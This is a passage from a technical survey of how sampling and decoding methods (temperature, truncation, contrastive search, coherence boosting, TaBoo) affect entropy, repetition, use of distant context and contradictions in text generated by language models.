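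Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, also used truncation, with k = 100 at T = 1. In 11 of 12 combinations of base model and task, longer outputs had lower entropy per token than shorter ones. Loops may explain part of this, since looping text has very low entropy and often runs to the length limit. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened or reversed the pattern in nearly every case.

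### Do errors cause more errors?

Rising entropy is consistent with error accumulation but doesn't prove that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Predictions might become less certain far from the prompt even without mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to change the context and keep everything else the same.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's context with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. The jump supports the idea that unfamiliar text makes a model less certain. But in the toy model a derailed text never recovers, which conflicts with the later fall, though truncation may have helped the model recover.

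Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of mistakes more directly. In each turn, a model had to look up a number in a list and add it to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers so that they could control how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so length alone had some effect.

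Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected, perhaps because they worked out each answer afresh instead of continuing the pattern. The experiment measured errors in sums rather than in word choice, so it can't show how much of the drift in prose has the same cause. But because the researchers inserted the errors and observed what followed, it provides causal evidence, which the original case against tail tokens lacked.

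### What lower entropy costs

If large base models drift, something else must explain the long coherent texts that people get from them. Cao and colleagues point to truncation, lower temperatures and post-training, all of which hold entropy down. These methods also raise log loss, which Cao and colleagues use to measure lost diversity. A model has a low log loss only if it gives a reasonable probability to everything people write, including the unusual parts.

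In the six-token example, lowering the temperature reduces entropy but raises log loss. Suppose people use the six tokens exactly as often as the model predicts at T = 1. The entropy and the log loss are then both 1.53. At T = 0.5, the entropy falls to 1.07, but the log loss rises to 1.70 because people still use C, D, E and F 35% of the time, while the model gives them a combined probability of only 14%.

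A plot of entropy against log loss can show the effect of temperature but not of top-k or nucleus sampling, because truncation makes both log loss and perplexity on human text infinite. Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.8 to 1, and each reduction in temperature lowered entropy and raised log loss. The temperature that balanced the two was similar for small and large models, which may be why people use similar sampling settings for both.

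Instruction tuning had the same two effects in Qwen2.5. The largest models changed most and became overconfident, with entropy below their log loss. In Llama 3, instruction tuning seemed to increase the calibration error instead, but the researchers suspect a fault in how their software tokenized the text.

For instruction-tuned models, a higher log loss is an imperfect sign of lost diversity. An assistant trained to write tidy answers will assign lower probability to Reddit stories, even if its own answers vary widely. Yang and colleagues measured the loss of diversity without using human text and also found a large effect. Post-training cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its original value, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a text.

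### Calibration without the cost

Braverman and colleagues proved that a model can be calibrated without raising its log loss by applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts and choosing the temperature that minimizes the log loss. This is impractical because rescaling the probabilities requires adding them up over every possible text, and even at 100 tokens there are far too many.

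Cao and colleagues found a procedure that avoids this sum. It gives each candidate token v the probability

P′(v) ∝ P(v)^(1 + α) · exp(−α · F(v)),

where F(v) is the future entropy, the total uncertainty the model would face in the rest of the text after choosing v. Ordinary temperature uses only the first factor and penalizes every unlikely token. The second factor penalizes tokens that lead to uncertain continuations. Suppose two tokens are equally probable, but one has a future entropy of 100 and the other 110. With α = 0.1, the first becomes 2.7 times as probable as the second. An unusual word that the model can continue well would lose less than one that derails it.

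The procedure works backwards from the last position, because F depends on how the model will choose all later tokens. At each position it picks the α that minimizes the log loss on human text, then trains a predictor of F for the position before. The theorem states that if every predictor has an average error of at most δ, and the slope of the log loss at each chosen α is at most ε, then for a text of T tokens

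|total entropy − total log loss| ≤ 2Tδ + Σ(1 + α_t)ε,

and the log loss is no higher than before. With accurate predictors, the gap per token is therefore small at any length. The proof assumes that such predictors can be trained in a reasonable time, which nobody has tested.

The procedure isn't practical as described. It needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token, or about 51 million predictors for 1,024 positions and GPT-2's vocabulary. To train each one, the model would have to complete many texts repeatedly to estimate how uncertain it would be.

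Looking only one token ahead takes much less computation, though it still requires running the model once for every candidate token. Braverman and colleagues tried this on a small model of an older type and lowered the perplexity of its long texts by almost 20 points. They also published more concise samples from a calibrated transformer, but they had chosen prompts for which the original model's output rambled.

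Better calibration may not produce text that people prefer. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested selective sampling, which also adjusts the probabilities of whole texts, and raters liked its output less than that of ordinary temperature sampling.

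## Whether sampling helps a model use distant context

A generated text can avoid loops and rising entropy but still contradict its opening. Temperature, top-k, nucleus, typical and min-p sampling can do little about this, because they work only on the next-token distribution. If removing the first ten pages of a story doesn't change that distribution, it doesn't change the candidate tokens or their rescaled probabilities either. Repetition penalties use the earlier text, but only to find matching tokens.

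### Why temperature can't single out distant information

Suppose a story last mentioned a character several pages ago. With the full context, the model gives her name a probability of 0.10 and "the" a probability of 0.20. With only the last few sentences, it gives the name 0.01 and "the" 0.20. The distant text makes the name ten times as probable, but the name is still less probable than "the". A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling, which lowers the odds of the name relative to "the" from 1:2 to 1:4.

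If the distant text had raised the name's probability to 0.40, the same temperature would have improved its odds from 2:1 to 4:1. Low temperature magnifies differences in probability whatever their source, so it helps only when the token that the distant text supports is already the most probable. Truncation has a similar weakness. Distant text might make a rare name a hundred times as probable, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and nucleus sampling could still discard it as part of the tail.

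A method that also uses the model's probabilities given only the recent text can make the name more likely than "the". Squaring each full-context probability and dividing by the recent-text probability gives 0.10²/0.01 = 1 for the name and 0.20²/0.20 = 0.2 for "the", so the odds become 5:1 in favor of the name. This requires running the model twice for each token.

The retrieval tests by Roush and colleagues are consistent with this limit, since the share of hidden values found at T = 1 was about the same under every sampling rule. But the limit applies to one token at a time. Over many tokens, sampling settings can still affect how closely a text follows its prompt, because one odd word can introduce a new topic that the model then continues.

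### Staying close to the prompt

See and colleagues generated stories with the smallest GPT-2 and with the story model from Fan and colleagues. Judging by the similarity of sentence vectors, both models' stories were closest to their prompts at small k. Much of that similarity may have come from copying rather than better use of the prompt, since GPT-2 generally reused far more of the prompt's wording than human writers did when k was below 100. But both models used fewer of the prompt's names than human writers did at every k smaller than the full vocabulary.

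In one prompt, the words "long live the queen" literally extend the queen's life. At k = 10, GPT-2 wrote a sentence that used "queen" three times and didn't develop the idea. At k = 1,000, it wrote about the Queen inspecting an abandoned plane, which is livelier but has little to do with the premise.

Two further tests involved no sampling because the models only scored human-written stories. In the first, See and colleagues computed the probability of each story after its real prompt and after nine others. The real prompt gave the highest probability in 80% of cases for GPT-2 and 40% for the Fan model, compared with 10% by chance. The second test compared the first fifteen sentences of a story with fourteen versions that each had two neighboring sentences swapped. GPT-2 scored at least one swapped version above the original in 2.2% of cases and the Fan model in 3.4%, compared with 93% by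 chance.

Sensitivity to the prompt and to the order of events depended on the model, whereas repetition depended mostly on k. The choice of k can't affect either sensitivity result. A model that recognizes the right order of events in a finished story may still not put events in the right order when it generates a story. See and colleagues observed that text generated with a high k lacked coherence across sentences, though they collected no human ratings.

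### What readers marked as errors

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, had the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 continue the first sentence of a news article by 80 to 145 tokens. Ten trained crowd workers then marked the faulty passages in each paragraph and sorted them into types. "Redundant" covered repeated wording and ideas. "Off-prompt" covered text that was unrelated to the prompt or contradicted it, such as a report of a shrinking Chinese economy after a headline about record growth. A passage that contradicted earlier generated text counted separately, as a self-contradiction.

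The researchers varied p from 0.4 to 0.96 at T = 1, and T from 0 to 1 at p = 0.96. More randomness reduced redundant text but increased off-prompt text. They published this breakdown only for these two types, so the results don't show how randomness affects self-contradiction.

Self-contradictions are hard to count. The smallest GPT-2 produced fewer than most of the other models, apparently because its text was too confused to contain clear claims that later text could contradict. Readers also overlook them. A single worker marked only 9% of the text that the other nine had marked as self-contradictory, compared with 35% for redundancy.

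Adding a frequency penalty reversed the overall effect of randomness. Greedy decoding went from having the most errors of any GPT-3 setting, even more than the largest GPT-2 at its ordinary setting, to having the fewest. Randomness had apparently helped by preventing repetition, and once the penalty prevented it, random choices mostly added other errors. Liquid AI's reasoning models behaved similarly after training had removed their loops.

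The best setting seemed to match human news writing, but this was partly because readers mark many things that aren't errors. When the researchers checked a sample of the marked errors, they estimated that 48% of those in the GPT-3 text were real, compared with 9% in the human text. The experiment shows that randomness can make a text stray from its prompt within a paragraph, but the paragraphs were too short to test whether a model uses information from several pages back.

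### Contrastive search

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, argued that random sampling can make a text diverge from its prompt or contradict it. In their example, the prompt says that a reviewer criticized a game's controls, and the text generated with nucleus sampling says that he praised its puzzles. The example is weak, since a reviewer can dislike the controls and enjoy the puzzles.

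Their dialogue experiments are better evidence, because conversational replies are usually short, which leaves greedy decoding little room to loop. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on English conversations and asked five people to rate replies to 200 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. Greedy replies scored 3.28 for coherence with the conversation, while replies from nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 scored 2.67. In Chinese, the scores were 3.01 and 2.78. But they tried only one nucleus setting, and a lower p or temperature might have scored as well as greedy decoding.

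To avoid repetition without random draws, they proposed contrastive search. From the k most probable tokens, it picks the token v with the highest value of

(1 − α) · P(v) − α · max s(v, x),

where x runs over all the earlier tokens and s is the similarity between the model's internal vectors for v and x. With α = 0.6, a token with a probability of 0.40 and a maximum similarity of 0.9 scores 0.16 − 0.54 = −0.38. A token with a probability of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, so contrastive search picks the second.

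Contrastive search compares each candidate token with the context, but only to penalize similarity. Similarity to a token in the prompt lowers a candidate's score just as similarity to a recent token does. Only the model's probability for the candidate, P(v), can favor a token for its connection to the prompt, so the method gives no extra weight to distant information.

Contrastive search needs token vectors that differ from one another. In GPT-2, the vectors of different tokens in a sentence had similarities above 0.95, so the penalty for resembling earlier tokens was almost the same for every candidate. Su and colleagues added a training objective that pushes the vectors apart. They then had a small GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages by 128 tokens, and five people rated 200 continuations per method.

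| Training and decoding | Repeated 4-grams | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, nucleus | 0.4% | 2.92 | 3.32 |
| Ordinary, contrastive search | 32.4% | 2.78 | 2.29 |
| With added objective, nucleus | 0.4% | 2.96 | 3.34 |
| With added objective, contrastive search | 0.3% | 3.25 | 3.57 |
| Human text | 0.3% | 3.70 | 3.71 |

With the added training, contrastive search produced significantly more coherent text than nucleus sampling and repeated just as little. On the ordinary model, it repeated heavily and was rated lower than nucleus sampling. Deterministic decoding can therefore avoid repetition and improve coherence, but with this English model it did so only after the added training.

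The experiment also casts doubt on vector similarity as a measure of coherence. On the ordinary model, the similarity between prompt and continuation was higher for contrastive search (0.599) than for nucleus sampling (0.577), but the raters ranked the two methods the other way round. Text that keeps repeating the prompt's subject can score well on this measure, and such repetition may also have inflated the similarity scores that See and colleagues recorded at small k.

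### How often distant text matters

If most tokens depend only on the last few sentences, a sampling method has few chances to help the model use earlier text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much recent text a model needs to predict the next token. They chose positions in human-written documents where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the full context. Then they showed the model only the last 32 tokens before each position and gradually added earlier text until the correct token was again at least 0.2 more probable than any other.

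In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of these positions. The figure excludes every position where the model was wrong or unsure even with the full context. It also doesn't measure changes in the probabilities of the other tokens, which matter for sampling. In a second test, Vakilian and colleagues therefore required the next-token distribution from the recent text to be close to the one from the full context. The table shows how often recent text was enough for Llama 3 8B.

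| Documents | Recent text | Enough for the correct token | Enough for a similar distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

By the second standard, distant text made a noticeable difference at more than half of the positions.

To measure closeness, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If Q is the average of distributions X and Y, this is

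√(½ · KL(X|Q) + ½ · KL(Y|Q)).

Calculating the measure after applying each decoding method shows how much of the distant text's influence remains. At a loose threshold of 0.2, recent text was often sufficient under every method. At a stricter threshold of 0.1, greedy decoding still needed only recent text in most cases, but nucleus sampling and top-k with k = 5 or 10 needed a large part of the document much more often.

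In the example of the character's name, greedy decoding writes "the" with or without the distant text, so the tenfold rise in the name's probability has no effect. With pure sampling, the chance of writing the name rises from 1% to 10%. Sampling therefore lets distant text influence the output more often than greedy decoding does. It is unclear whether this improves the text, because the model may have raised the probability of the wrong tokens, and Vakilian and colleagues generated no text in this test.

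### Contrasting the full context with recent text

Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, tried to strengthen the influence of distant text. They suggested that models underuse it because each training passage teaches them to predict tokens after contexts of every length, from a single token up to the maximum. The same parameters are used for all these predictions, and tokens that depend on distant text are rare.

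Their method combines the model's predictions from contexts of different lengths. In the version they used for generating text, the new probability of a token v is

P′(v) ∝ P_full(v)^(1 + a) / P_recent(v)^a,

where P_recent is the prediction from only the last k tokens and a sets the strength of the correction. With a = 1, this is the earlier calculation that made the name five times as probable as "the".

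In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and later has to repeat her name. With the full conversation, the model gave "Alex" a slightly higher probability (1.9%) than "Natasha" (1.7%). With only the recent text, it gave "Natasha" 0.0042%. Coherence boosting with a = 0.5 raised "Natasha" to 20.5% and left "Alex" at 2.2%. Lowering the temperature instead would have increased the lead of "Alex".

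The clearest results come from LAMBADA, a test in which people can guess the last word of a passage from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. Coherence boosting raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters from 57.3% to 73.5%. On this test, the method divided a word's probability given the full context by a power of its probability given only the recent text. The best exponent fell from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3, so larger models needed less correction.

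For ordinary text, the researchers used a much weaker correction, a = 0.05, which would raise the odds of the character's name in the earlier example only from 0.50 to 0.56. GPT-2 Large continued the first sentences of 5,000 web pages by up to 200 tokens. They called a token long-dependent if the model gave it a probability of at least 20% with the full context but less than 5% with only the last 20 tokens. They also measured how many of the different tokens in a text recurred at least 50 positions after their first use.

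| Method | Perplexity | Long-dependent tokens | Tokens recurring 50+ positions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 23.53 | 3.28% | 12.92% |
| T = 0.9 | 10.60 | 4.15% | 16.36% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.48 | 3.62% | 15.06% |
| Nucleus with boosting, k = 32 | 12.81 | 3.98% | 15.54% |
| Human text | 13.19 | 4.03% | 15.95% |

Text sampled at a temperature of 0.9 was closer to human text than nucleus-sampled text on both measures. Whitammer and colleagues inferred from this that nucleus sampling favors tokens that are predictable from recent text. However, nucleus sampling produced more long-dependent tokens than pure sampling did. A long-dependent token must have a probability of at least 20%, so any method that favors probable tokens will tend to pick more of them. The temperature setting had lower perplexity than the nucleus setting, which suggests it was less random. A comparison at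 equal perplexity might show no difference.

Coherence boosting increased the share of long-dependent tokens with a smaller change in perplexity. But a higher share is almost guaranteed, because the method directly favors tokens that become more probable with the full context. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether readers would have found the boosted text more coherent.

A strong correction can also do harm. In dialogue tests with a = 0.7 and the full-context probability left unchanged, replies were more relevant to the conversation by some automatic measures, but were more often ungrammatical and contained invented words. Dividing by a very small probability can give even an absurd token a high score. Suppose distant text raises that token's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand. At a = 1 it would score 0.0001²/0.00000001 = 1, as high as the character's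 name.

### Boosting only some tokens

Vakilian and colleagues avoided this problem by using the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. Their method, TaBoo, compares the distribution from the full context with the one from the last 32 tokens. If the two are similar, it changes nothing. Otherwise it finds the tokens in the nucleus whose probability is more than 0.05 higher with the full context, multiplies their probabilities by a constant and rescales. The character's name gains 0.09, so it qualifies, and a constant of 4 would make it twice as probable as "the". The absurd token gains only 0.0001, so TaBoo doesn't boost it.

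TaBoo was tested on questions about stories and other long documents, with answers scored by how many words they shared with a reference answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Llama 3 8B scored 32.0 out of 100 with TaBoo and 24.0 with nucleus sampling, while Qwen2-7B scored 38.5 with TaBoo and 33.6 with nucleus sampling. TaBoo also scored higher than context-aware decoding, which applies a contrast to every token, in ten of eleven combinations of model and dataset.

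Part of the gain may come from less randomness. The researchers generated five answers to each question and reported the average score and the best of the five. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, TaBoo raised Qwen2-7B's average from 59.4 to 63.2, but the best-of-five score fell from 80.5 to 79.2. Apparently, the model could already find many of the answers, and with TaBoo it found them more consistently. Greedy decoding or a lower temperature might have had a similar effect, but the main comparison included neither.

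### Contradictions in long stories

These question-answering tests have short answers, whereas a long story has to stay consistent with thousands of its own details. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to find contradictions. GPT-5 with reasoning had 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52 and the open model Qwen3-32B had 0.54. All these models date from 2025.

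The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic checker found 55% of the 1,000 errors planted in a test. Two professional novelists found only 17%, which suggests that ordinary coherence ratings miss most contradictions.

Many of the contradictions concerned facts from much earlier in the story. For conflicting dates and times, the average distance between the original statement and the contradiction was 30% of the story's length, or about 2,700 words in a story of 9,000. Errors of narrative perspective, such as a switch from "I" to "she", had an average distance of only 5%.

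Li and colleagues also measured entropy in stories by two Qwen3 models. Entropy was higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole, by 19% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 30-billion-parameter one. They concluded that models tend to make these errors when uncertain. But contradictions usually involve specific details such as names and numbers, which are harder to predict than ordinary wording even when correct. Comparing contradictory details with correct ones of the same kind would have been more informative.

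Even if uncertainty causes contradictions, a lower temperature might not prevent them. Suppose a character has green eyes, and the model gives "green" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.3. A temperature of 0.5 reduces the odds of the error from 1:2 to 1:4. If the two probabilities are swapped, the same temperature makes the error more likely. Li and colleagues measured entropy at a single setting (T = 0.7, k = 20 and p = 0.95), so their results can't show which case is more common. Roush and colleagues varied the sampling rule in long fiction, but their judge scored passages of 1,500 tokens, which is a poor way to detect conflicts with much earlier text.

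Researchers could test whether sampling helps a model use distant context by generating stories from the same prompts at several temperatures and counting the contradictions. They would also have to count loops, since a story that repeats one paragraph for pages may contain few contradictions.

*ConWriter* (2026) describes strong commercial models as still prone to inconsistency in long stories. Its remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a memory, consistency checks and repairs during writing. Such a system can check a new sentence against a recorded fact even if the model's next-token distribution no longer reflects that fact.
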